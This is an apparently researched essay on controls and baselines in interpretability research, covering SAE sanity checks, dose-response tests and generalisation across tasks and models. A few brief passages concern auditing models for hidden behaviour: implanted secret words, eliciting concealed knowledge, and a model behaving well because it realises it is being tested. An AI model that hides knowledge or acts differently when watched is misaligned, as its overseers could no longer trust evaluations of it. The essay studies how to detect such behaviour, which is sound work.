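A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. With the arguments 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" evidently caused the error, since Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the arguments "a" and "b".

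Each investigation includes several such edits and produces claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. To score an interpretability tool, Karvonen and colleagues give another agent the conversation and a claim, and ask how likely the claim is to be true. The tool is useful if the agent judges claims better with the tool than with the conversation alone.

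The agent's predictions did not improve with any of the three tools tested: activation oracles, SAEs, and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. This held for both target models and for agents from three companies. Researchers had found all three kinds of tool helpful in earlier auditing games.

Karvonen and colleagues think implanted quirks are easier for auditors because they show up as something out of place. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. In natural cases such as Gemma's mistake, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which part of it mattered. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever the connection between them. Only 0.6% of the natural-language autoencoder's true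 claims included such a connection.

The approach has clear advantages over model organisms. The behaviours arose in ordinary training, so narrow fine-tuning can't have left traces or damage, and every label comes from a measured change in the model's behaviour. But the approach lacks the certainty that makes a positive control useful, because nobody knows whether the activations contain the connection in a form that any tool could read. The best achievable score is therefore unknown, and the null result may mean that the tools missed the connection, that reading activations can't reveal it, or that the agent failed to use the information it received.

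In another of the study's experiments, the researchers trained two small models to predict the effects of such edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. A model that could draw on its own internal state should have predicted itself better than the other model could. This did not happen, so the experiment gives no evidence that the models had usable information beyond the conversation, though it doesn't rule that out.

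The test also covers only causes that can be isolated by editing the prompt, and anyone with access to the model could identify those without the tool. Auditors most need interpretability when prompt edits can't isolate the cause, such as when they suspect that a model behaved well because it realised it was being tested. If a tool fails on the easier cases, that is some evidence that it will fail on the harder ones, but the two may depend on different information.

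Some researchers defend these tools as sources of hypotheses, much as Peng and colleagues defended SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools are useful for generating hypotheses, but they show that a claim of discovery also needs a baseline.

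*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests techniques for eliciting secret knowledge on Chinese language models that censor certain subjects. The researchers did not have to implant a secret, and they can check the models' answers against independently known facts. For each question, though, they need separate evidence that the model knows the answer, because a technique cannot elicit a fact the model never learned.

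## Negative controls and tests of sensitivity

A program that reported a board representation in every network would pass a positive control on Othello-GPT, but its reports would be uninformative because it would also report one in a network with random weights. A detection multiplies the odds that the structure is present by *s*/*f*, where *s* is the method's sensitivity and *f* is its false-positive rate. Both are 1 for this program, so a detection doesn't change the odds. For a method with a sensitivity of 0.95, a detection multiplies the odds by 19 if *f* is 0.05, but by only 1.9 if *f* is 0.50. A positive control provides evidence only about *s*, so researchers need a negative control to learn about *f*.

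| Positive control | Negative control | A detection on a new target | A null result on a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method finds the structure | Method finds nothing | Evidence that the structure is present | Evidence of absence, if the target is about as easy to detect as the control |
| Method finds the structure | Method "finds" it here too | Weak evidence or none | Can still be evidence of absence, if false alarms are only occasional |
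| Method misses the structure | Method finds nothing | Evidence of presence, if the method detects some other known structure | No evidence |
| Method misses the structure | Method "finds" it here | No evidence until someone finds the fault | No evidence until someone finds the fault |

False alarms weaken detections more than they weaken null results. With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.50, a null result still favours absence by a factor of (1 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.95) = 10, because the method rarely misses structure that is present.

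### Shuffled labels and selectivity

The simplest negative control for a probe is to shuffle its training labels. *Towards Trustworthy Biological Alignment in TabPFN-Probed Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured how well molecular activity in tissue can be predicted from the activations of UNI, a model of microscope images. The score was 0.303 with the true labels, 0.016 with shuffled labels and −0.006 when random numbers replaced the activations, so the probe's performance evidently depended on both the true labels and UNI's activations.

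A good negative control removes the target structure and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Shuffling the labels removes too much, because it destroys every relationship between activations and labels, including shortcuts. Tissue sections differ in both appearance and molecular activity, so a probe can score well by recognising the section. The large gap between UNI's scores with real labels (0.303) and shuffled labels (0.016) therefore couldn't show whether the probe relied on this shortcut. When a further control removed the shortcut by restricting the probe to a single section, UNI's score fell to 0.120. Part of that fall may be due to the smaller training set, which had at most 256 examples instead of 512.

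Ordinary shuffling also can't show how much a probe memorises. If every label is random, no probe can predict the labels of new examples, however powerful it is. Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore designed *control tasks*, which a probe can learn, but only by memorising. To build one for parts of speech, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it fixed. "Run" might count as an adjective in every sentence. A language model can't have learned this assignment, but a probe can memorise it from the training sentences and apply it to the same words in new ones. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

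$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose two probes each tag 96% of words correctly, but one scores 72% on the control task and the other 92%. Their selectivities are 24 and 4 percentage points. The second probe could have got most of its score by memorising the usual tag of each word, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

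Selectivity can change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate at tagging than probes on the second layer, but much less selective.

A control task measures what the probe can do by itself but not how much of the answer is visible in the text, so a selective probe still needs a comparison with a text-only classifier such as Garg's.

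### Untrained models

An untrained model often scores well above chance. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical image models represent the same images alike. They took 2,500 chest X-rays, found the 10 nearest neighbours of each in one model's activations, and counted how many were also among its 10 nearest neighbours in another model. Two random sets of neighbours would share 0.4%. The 18 public models shared 9.1% on average with each other and 3.6% with a network that had random weights. Their agreement was therefore about 23 times the chance level, but 2.5 times the level for the untrained network. The comparison with the untrained network is fairer, because X-rays that look alike tend to have similar activations even when the weights are random.

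An untrained model can also expose a broken measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared two trained language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and then compared untrained copies of them. On two standard measures of similarity, centred kernel alignment and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, the untrained models looked more alike in their middle layers than the trained ones. A researcher who had used either measure without this comparison could have mistaken a high score for something the models had learned in common. The study's own test for clusters of related inputs behaved better, with none of 20 results significant on the untrained models. (A test that never detects anything would do equally well there, so it also has to succeed on trained models.)

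Heap and colleagues applied the same control to SAEs in 2025 by training them on transformers with random weights. An automated test rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. One likely reason is that a random network's activations still depend on the current token. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Similarly, Simon and Zou found features for single amino acids even with shuffled weights.

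An SAE feature for "Tuesday" in a random network can be accurate, because the network's activations do distinguish that word from others. But the network is untrained, so training can't have given it a concept of Tuesday. An untrained model is therefore a negative control for claims about what training gave a network, but not for claims about what its activations distinguish.

### Randomising part of the method

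Researchers can also keep the trained model and replace part of the method with something random. If the score hardly changes, it can't depend much on the replaced part.

*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, a study of affective audio, used a negative control to test a technique for adapting a model to a new collection of sounds without new labels. The technique adjusts the statistics of the old collection to match those of the new one, and it recovered 22% of the performance lost in the move. Matching an unrelated third collection instead recovered 14%, so about two-thirds of the apparent benefit did not depend on the new collection.

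Researchers usually compare an intervention with the same intervention on random directions, but the random directions have to be comparable. In a pretrained Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, Jiang found that removing the probe's direction for parity barely changed the activations, because they varied no more along that direction than along a random one. The resulting 0.02% drop in performance therefore didn't show that the model could do without parity. When Jiang removed all the directions from which a linear probe could read parity, the model lost almost all its performance. Jiang now interprets a single-direction result only if the activations vary at least three times as much along the probe's direction as along random ones.

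### Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests of SAEs can tell a trained dictionary from a largely random one. They began with synthetic vectors whose features they knew, a setup similar to SynthSAEBench but smaller. Each 100-dimensional vector was a sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200, with directions chosen at random. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 features and 20 active at a time.

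In one of the two versions of the data, every feature was active in 1 of 160 samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, yet BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which allows the same fixed number of active features in every sample, recovered 99.9%. TopK's success is a useful positive control because it shows that the other three types missed features that could be recovered.

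In the second version, some features were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in language models. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can reconstruct so much from so few features because, under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7% of features account for half of all activity and the most common 9% for about 59%. An SAE that learned only these could explain more than half of the variance.

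The best achievable score in the second version is less clear, because the rarest features appear about once in 300,000 samples. TopK scored 43%, so the other types missed features they could have found, but 100% is not a realistic expectation.

Korznikov and colleagues had no list of the true features in real models, so they built three deliberately weakened SAEs. An SAE's *encoder* determines which features are active, and its *decoder* holds the direction that each active feature contributes to the reconstruction.

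- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* may adjust its random directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The *frozen encoder* has random input weights. It learns only the thresholds for activation and the decoder.

They added the soft-frozen version after noticing that ordinary SAEs do most of their learning early. One SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training and 86% at the end. At the 5% point, most of its directions had moved little.

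The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE and 160 active at a time. On automated interpretation, the trained SAE scored 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the best baseline and 0.50 for guessing. The table shows the other results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12. Sparse probing uses a single feature, and the causal editing score is the overall RAVEL score.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
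|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* states in its abstract that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The table shows that the baseline scores for probing and editing come from different baselines. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE at probing but is far behind at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

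### How random were the baselines?

A soft-frozen decoder can still learn directions that partly match true features. Let *r* be a feature's random starting direction and *t* a true feature at right angles to it. The combination 0.8*r* + 0.6*t* has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with *r*, so the rule allows it, and its cosine with *t* is 0.6. By comparison, the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with *t*. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a given feature closely, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough to edit a fact.

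When they tightened the rule to a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31 with *t*, causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64. So the baseline's performance depends little on the exact limit, although a cosine of 0.31 is still three times the value expected by chance.

Freezing the decoder is also a poor negative control for sparse probing, because probing uses only feature activations. The encoder produces these, and it was still trained in both decoder baselines. Chanin's experiment supports this, since shuffling the decoder's directions hardly changed the probing score. The proper control is the frozen encoder. It scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing, so it kept about 62% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing (calculated before rounding). With over 70,000 random features to choose from, a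 researcher will find some that correlate with almost any concept. This is a serious weakness in the test, although training the encoder does improve the score.

In causal editing, as already seen with RAVEL, an edit that changes nothing can score about 0.50. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Random baselines came close to those scores, but the scores were themselves barely above 0.50. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE did well, and the frozen decoder's margin over 0.50 was only about a quarter as large.

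The significance tests are also evidence that the baselines don't simply match trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two 30 times, across two SAE types, three layers and five versions of the baselines. The trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of the 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the nonsignificant results don't establish that the baselines performed equally well.

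The synthetic results also depend on details. With 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, a feature and its nearest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, TopK again recovered features best and Matryoshka did worst. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features on that benchmark. The two groups scored recovery differently and may have trained their SAEs differently, so it is too early to judge any one type.

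Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. The evidence supports that description, since a probing score of 0.72 means little unless the reader knows that random encoder weights reach 0.64. Korznikov's group recommends training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the comparison with several random seeds, and reporting the gap on each test separately.

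### Adding a known signal in rising amounts

A negative control shows where a method should report nothing, and an ordinary positive control shows that it can report something. Neither shows how weak a signal it would still detect. To find out, researchers can add a signal of known strength and raise the dose:

1. Take activations that do not contain the target structure.
2. Pick a random direction and add a fixed amount along it to half of the examples. Express the amount as a share of the activations' normal spread in that direction.
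3. Run the whole method, including its rule for declaring a detection.
4. Repeat with many random directions at each dose and record how often the method detects the signal.

The table shows possible results for an imaginary probe. The last column applies the formula for null results, starting from even odds that a signal of this strength is present.

| Dose (share of normal spread) | Runs with a detection | Chance that the signal is present after a null |
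|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 72% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 4% |

As the dose increases, the detection rate would start at the false-positive rate of 5%, climb most steeply around a dose of 0.3, pass 80% at about 0.45 and level off near 100%. A null result from this probe is good evidence against a signal of 0.6 but almost no evidence against a signal of 0.1.

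Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used a known-dose control in their study of medical image models. They built in shared structure at doses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, first in two random sets of vectors and then in the data used to train two small models. Before interpreting any low agreement, they required the measure to be at its floor at dose 0 and to rise with the dose. Putting the dose in the training data is the harder test, because a model has to learn the structure before the measure can detect it.

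This check was needed because one of the main findings was a low score. Two models trained on the same diagnostic labels, differing only in their random seed, shared 6% to 10% of nearest neighbours on chest X-rays. The score might have been low because the measure could not detect agreement. But models trained with other objectives shared 41% to 80% on the same measure, which provides a second positive control, using full-sized models. Requiring only that the score rise with the dose is not enough, because a measure that stayed flat up to a dose of 0.6 and then climbed would miss moderate agreement.

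*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) did record where detection begins. The study had a null result on whether a set of descriptors carried information that conventional measurements miss, and it injected exactly that kind of information at six doses:

| Dose | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.161 | 0.142 | 0.176 | 0.272 | 0.346 | 0.325 |

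Detection became reliable at a dose of 1. The score did not rise steadily with dose, and at 0.25 it was lower than with no signal, so a single run at a low dose would have been misleading.

The dose also has to be on the same scale as the real data. Adding a signal increases the variation in the data, so a dose of 1 does not account for all of it. If the signal and the original variation are independent and equally large, the signal's standard deviation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the combined standard deviation. On that scale, the study measured a detection threshold of 0.710, and the real descriptors scored 0.092. The null result is therefore evidence against a signal nearly eight times stronger than the one observed, and the study makes no claim about weaker signals.

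Such a curve also applies only to the type of signal the researchers injected. A probe that reliably detects a signal added along one direction may miss one stored as a product of two variables, as disc colour is in Othello-GPT.

### When the control is much stronger than the target

Even if all the controls pass, a null result can provide almost no evidence if the effect in the positive control is much larger than the effect the researcher is looking for. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* therefore reports, with every null result, a *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest effect that the test would probably have found.

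Suppose a researcher records the heart rates of 100 listeners and looks for a correlation of 0.05 with some property of the music. She uses physical movement, which has a correlation of 0.5 with heart rate, as a positive control. The test detects the control more than 99% of the time, but it detects a correlation of 0.05 only about 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false positive rate. A null result is therefore only about 1.03 times (0.95/0.92) as likely if there is no correlation as it is if the correlation is 0.05. The minimum detectable effect, at the conventional 80% chance of detection, is a correlation of about 0.28. She would need around 3,100 listeners to lower it to 0.05.

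In the audio study, the researchers tried to predict listeners' physiological responses from the sound, from ratings predicted from the sound, and from the listeners' own ratings. None of these predictions reached a third of the best achievable level. They say they failed to recover the information by any method they tried, but they don't claim it is absent, partly because they didn't measure how performance changes with more physiological training data.

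Researchers can correct the mismatch by weakening the control until it is about as strong as the target. If they don't know the target's strength, they can state the smallest effect that would matter to their argument and weaken the control to that level. In the example, the researcher could add noise to the movement data until the correlation fell to 0.05. The control would then fail, and she would know before looking at the music that her study was too small.

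### Fixing the pass mark before the run

A researcher should choose the pass mark before seeing the scores, because afterwards she can nearly always find one that the control passes. The mark should depend on the conclusion she wants to draw. A single success is weak evidence, since a method with a sensitivity of 5% would still succeed once in twenty attempts. If all *n* independent runs succeed, she can be 95% confident that the sensitivity is at least *s* when *sⁿ* is at most 0.05. As discussed earlier, a null result needs a sensitivity of about 0.68 to count as substantial evidence and about 0.91 to count as strong evidence. Showing the first takes eight successes out of eight, and showing the second takes 32 out of 32. The same calculation for negative controls requires 59 runs without a false alarm to show that the false-positive rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

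With more runs, a few false alarms are acceptable, and the researcher can specify in advance how many. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) tested a method for hiding a detectable pattern in model-generated DNA sequences. The analysis plan allowed at most eight positive results among ordinary sequences in each condition, in order to show a false-positive rate below 1%. The method met that limit in every condition. In a secondary control, which checked sequences with the wrong key, the upper bound on the rate was 1.015% in one condition, which a researcher choosing the limit afterwards might have rounded to 1%.

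The criterion for passing a test can also specify where the effect must appear. In the audio study, the researchers suspected that their model predicted perceived happiness poorly because its inputs lacked information about harmony. Adding 39 descriptors of harmony was bound to improve some predictions, so they decided beforehand to count the test as passed only if the gain was concentrated on happiness. Prediction of happiness improved by 0.132, compared with an average of 0.045 on the other seven scales, which served as the negative control.

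Some test settings have no principled value. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), a study of whether language models have memorised published properties of molecules, varied its two chosen constants to see how much its results depended on them. At nearly every setting, the study detected its positive control in all 22 cases and its control with recent data in none. At the strictest value of one constant, all 22 positive cases became untestable, and the study's total detections fell from 89 to 62. A researcher who picked that value would have had no working positive control, and so no basis for interpreting the null results.

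Setting a criterion in advance also obliges researchers to report when they fail to meet it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had planned to claim that agreement between models helps classifiers transfer only if agreement and transfer were correlated under one particular transfer method. The correlation was 0.24 and not significant, so they reported that the criterion was not met. Under a second method, the correlation was 0.63 and highly significant. They reported that too, but labelled it as an analysis added after they had set their criteria and treated it as needing confirmation in a later study.

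## How far success on a control carries over

Passing a positive control shows that a method works on one task. Researchers usually want to conclude that it works in general, which assumes that the method is as sensitive on tasks where nobody knows the answer as it was on the control. This assumption usually overstates the method's sensitivity, because the structures that are easiest to verify tend to be the easiest to find.

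### What makes a task favourable

The target structure in a good control usually has a strong signal. Disc ownership affects which moves are legal, so training pushes Othello-GPT to represent it clearly. A variable that only slightly changes the next word may have a much weaker signal. In a comparison of two averages, a signal half as strong takes about four times as many examples to detect.

The variables used as controls also tend to have few possible values. A thousand labelled examples contain about 500 of each answer to a balanced yes-or-no question, or about 143 of each day of the week. If the variable is which of RAVEL's 3,552 cities a text is about, most of the cities don't appear in a thousand examples.

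In many verified controls, the model represents the target structure linearly, because researchers used linear probes to verify them. A model may represent a harder target along a curve or as a product of variables, as Othello-GPT does with disc colour.

A program can label every square of a board correctly, but people who label texts as deceptive or harmful make mistakes. If 10% of the labels for a yes-or-no variable are wrong at random, a method with a true accuracy of *a* scores 0.1 + 0.8*a*. A perfect method then scores 90%, and the measured gap in accuracy between any two methods is a fifth smaller than the true gap.

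Small models have fewer places to search. With a false-positive rate of 5% per layer, a search through the 8 layers of Othello-GPT produces 0.4 false positives on average, and a search through the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B produces 4. To offset the increase, the researcher has to require stronger evidence at each layer, which lowers the method's sensitivity.

Developers also often tune a method on the task they later use to show that it works. Suppose a method can pass a control only by luck, with a 10% chance for each combination of layer, dictionary size and threshold. After 20 independent combinations, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. On a new target, the researcher has no known answer to check the results against, so she can't choose a combination this way.

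Several modest differences can add up to a large loss. Suppose a method detects the control 95% of the time, and each of these six differences reduces its remaining sensitivity by 15%. Its sensitivity on the target is then 0.95 × 0.85⁶, or about 0.36. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a null result would favour absence by a factor of 19 at the control's sensitivity, but by only about 1.5 at the target's. The 15% is invented, and real losses may not multiply in this way.

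### What several successes can show

Testing more tasks helps, but less than researchers might expect. The calculation that gave the number of runs for a pass mark also works for tasks. If a researcher draws *k* tasks at random from all the tasks of interest and a method passes every one, the 95% lower bound on its success rate *p* is

$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Tasks passed, out of the same number tried | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
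|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

Most papers in the audit of genomics research showed one to three successes. Even with random sampling, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, and three rule out only those below 37%. Failures also have to be counted for the lower bound to be correct. Nine passes out of ten give a lower bound of 61%, but a researcher who leaves out the failure and reports nine out of nine would claim 72%.

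Even these bounds do not apply to favourable tasks, because researchers did not draw those tasks at random. Suppose 20% of the tasks of interest are easy, and a method succeeds on 99% of those but only 30% of the rest. Its overall success rate is about 44%. It would pass ten randomly drawn tasks about once in 3,800 attempts, but ten easy ones 90% of the time. Ten passes on easy tasks are therefore good evidence that the method works on easy tasks, but almost no evidence about how well it works on the rest.

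The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If ten tasks use the same model and a method either suits that model or doesn't, the ten may succeed or fail together, and the bound could be as low as 5%. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied 110 pairs drawn from 11 language models. Their confidence intervals became two to three times as wide when they accounted for pairs sharing models.

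### Claims stronger than their methods

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, measured a related kind of overreach, in which a paper's wording implies more than its method can establish. They distinguished three levels of evidence. Take a model that refuses some requests:

- *Association*: a probe can predict refusal from the activations.
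- *Intervention*: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses.
- *Counterfactual*: on one particular prompt that the model answered, different activations would have made it refuse.

One study coded 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the level of claim that each method supports with the level that the wording implies. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% were worded above the level their method supports (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). For 12.4%, the wording was two levels too high, as when a probe result is described as "the model encodes X". The overall rate falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as overstatements.

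Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, produced the main ratings with human oversight. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims from fixed instructions. The share of claims each model judged overstated ranged from 34% to 66%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42%. Agreement among the seven (Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.66 on the methods but 0.56 on the wording, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

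Some of the disagreement is about what ordinary words mean. The coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A probe result reported as "the model encodes X" would not be an overstatement by the checklist's standard.

"About half" is therefore a rough figure, and Joshi and colleagues say nobody should cite it as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. It also measures how causal the wording is, not how broad. They describe generalising from a single kind of data as common but give no rate, so we can't tell from the study how often papers turn a result on one favourable task into a general claim.

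### A label that works in English

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether the labels that language models write for SAE features carry over from a setting where they succeed to another. A feature labelled "political leaders" should respond to sentences about political leaders in any language. Serbian allows an unusually clean test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple program converts one into the other without changing a word.

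Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers. He selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose labels described content. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
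|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |

The labels become more reliable in deeper layers in English but less reliable in Serbian. A researcher who used only an English control would overestimate their reliability in Serbian and get the trend across layers wrong.

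The gap between English and Serbian is probably exaggerated, because Karne chose features that were already active in English and Russian. That choice favours neither Serbian alphabet, so the comparison between Cyrillic and Latin is more reliable. At layer 53, features failed to activate on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

The study provides less evidence about labels in particular. When Karne also included features whose labels described surface form, the miss rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the result may reflect how features in general respond to Serbian. A related feature may also have been active in place of the missing one. Karne tested the labels only on Gemma models.

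### When the data change

An intervention that has little effect on familiar data can have a large effect on new data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fit two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. The models saw no training strings that separate the rules, such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each but isn't properly nested.

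The researchers then forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so anyone who had tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. On the new strings, accuracy changed substantially, falling in some models and rising in others. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, perhaps partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much.

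Some heads also changed what they attended to. Heads of one type attend either to positions that break the nesting rule or to positions that follow it, depending on how the string ends. On the new strings, all of these heads should have attended to positions that follow the rule, but 25% consistently attended to positions that break it.

Other findings did carry over. The attention patterns that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues saw on familiar strings helped predict which rule a model would follow on new strings, even where the patterns did not cause the behaviour. The researchers caution that their tasks have known rules and that similar analyses may be difficult in larger models.

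### What transfer between models depends on

Armstrong and colleagues found a condition under which tools carry over. They built simple tools in one language model and moved them to another through a linear map fitted to both models' activations on the same unlabelled texts. One tool scores how likely a candidate answer is to be correct, and they tested it on two question sets, ARC and TruthfulQA. Another classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

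For the correctness tool, the table shows the transferred tool's improvement as a share of the improvement from the target model's own tool. A negative number means the transferred tool did worse than the model's unaided choice of answers.

| Texts used to fit the map | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
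| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled texts from the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The target models' own review classifiers averaged 89.5%, so the best map lost no accuracy on reviews. The result for ARC is more surprising, because the 5,400 ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC. However, those 600 had no answers attached, and the correctness tool works on a question followed by a candidate answer. Sharing a dataset with the target was not enough, because the texts also had to produce the kind of activations that the tool uses.

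Armstrong and colleagues give a mathematical reason. A linear map can learn only about directions in which its training activations vary. Suppose they vary along the first of two dimensions but not the second, and the tool's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The map can carry over only (0.6, 0), and the length of that part, 0.6, is the tool's *coverage*. Across more than 16,000 runs, tools with higher coverage tended to transfer better.

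The same idea could help researchers choose controls, though the study did not test this. If activations vary in some directions only on the target task, success on the control is weak evidence of how the method handles those directions. The check is limited when a method finds nothing, because the researcher then has no direction whose coverage she can calculate. The evidence comes from three tools that each use a single direction, so it may not extend to circuits or curved structures.

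### When are two models similar enough?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending a finding from one model to another. Researchers study a few available models, and nobody has defined what a representative sample of language models would be. Trott proposes five respects in which components of two models might correspond:

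- *Function*: they do the same job.
- *Position*: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- *Development*: they appear at the same stage of training.
- *Relation*: they connect to other components in the same way.
- *Configuration*: they occupy corresponding regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards function as the minimum and the others as further evidence. He tried two of the five, position and development, on attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. He examined Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times from different random starting weights.

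The heads consistently appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's attention to the preceding token. The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some training runs and in layer 4 in others.

A laboratory that wants to use such a head as a positive control in a new Pythia model could therefore expect to find one, but it should search for the head again rather than assume it is in the same layer. There is little evidence for a broader claim, because Trott compared closely related models trained on the same data and identified the heads by their attention patterns without testing their effect on the output.

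Trott argues that even if researchers can run automated tools on each new model, such a theory would still help to describe and explain the differences they find. In practice, the automated search also needs its own positive control in each new model. Induction heads are a good candidate because researchers can verify them again in each model, and Trott notes that they recur across model sizes with similar functions, training stages, relative positions and connections to other heads.

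### Evaluation in tiers

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose grading methods on five tiers of evidence, called TRUST:

1. The model is accurate, and the explanation is faithful to it and useful to the people who need it.
2. Independent experts can check the output efficiently, with safeguards such as blind review and negative controls.
3. The output is stable under small changes, and different readers understand it in the same way.
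4. The method works beyond its original data and task.
5. The method leads to new predictions that later experiments confirm.

Tier 4 comes closest to addressing the problem of favourable controls. It requires tests on at least dozens of diverse tasks, a statement of where the method applies, and success in settings with a known answer. If "dozens" means 36 and the method passes them all, the lower bound on its success rate is 92%, but only if the 36 are a random sample. Diversity partly substitutes for random sampling. It makes all the tasks less likely to share the same advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that harder tasks appear in proportion to how common they are.

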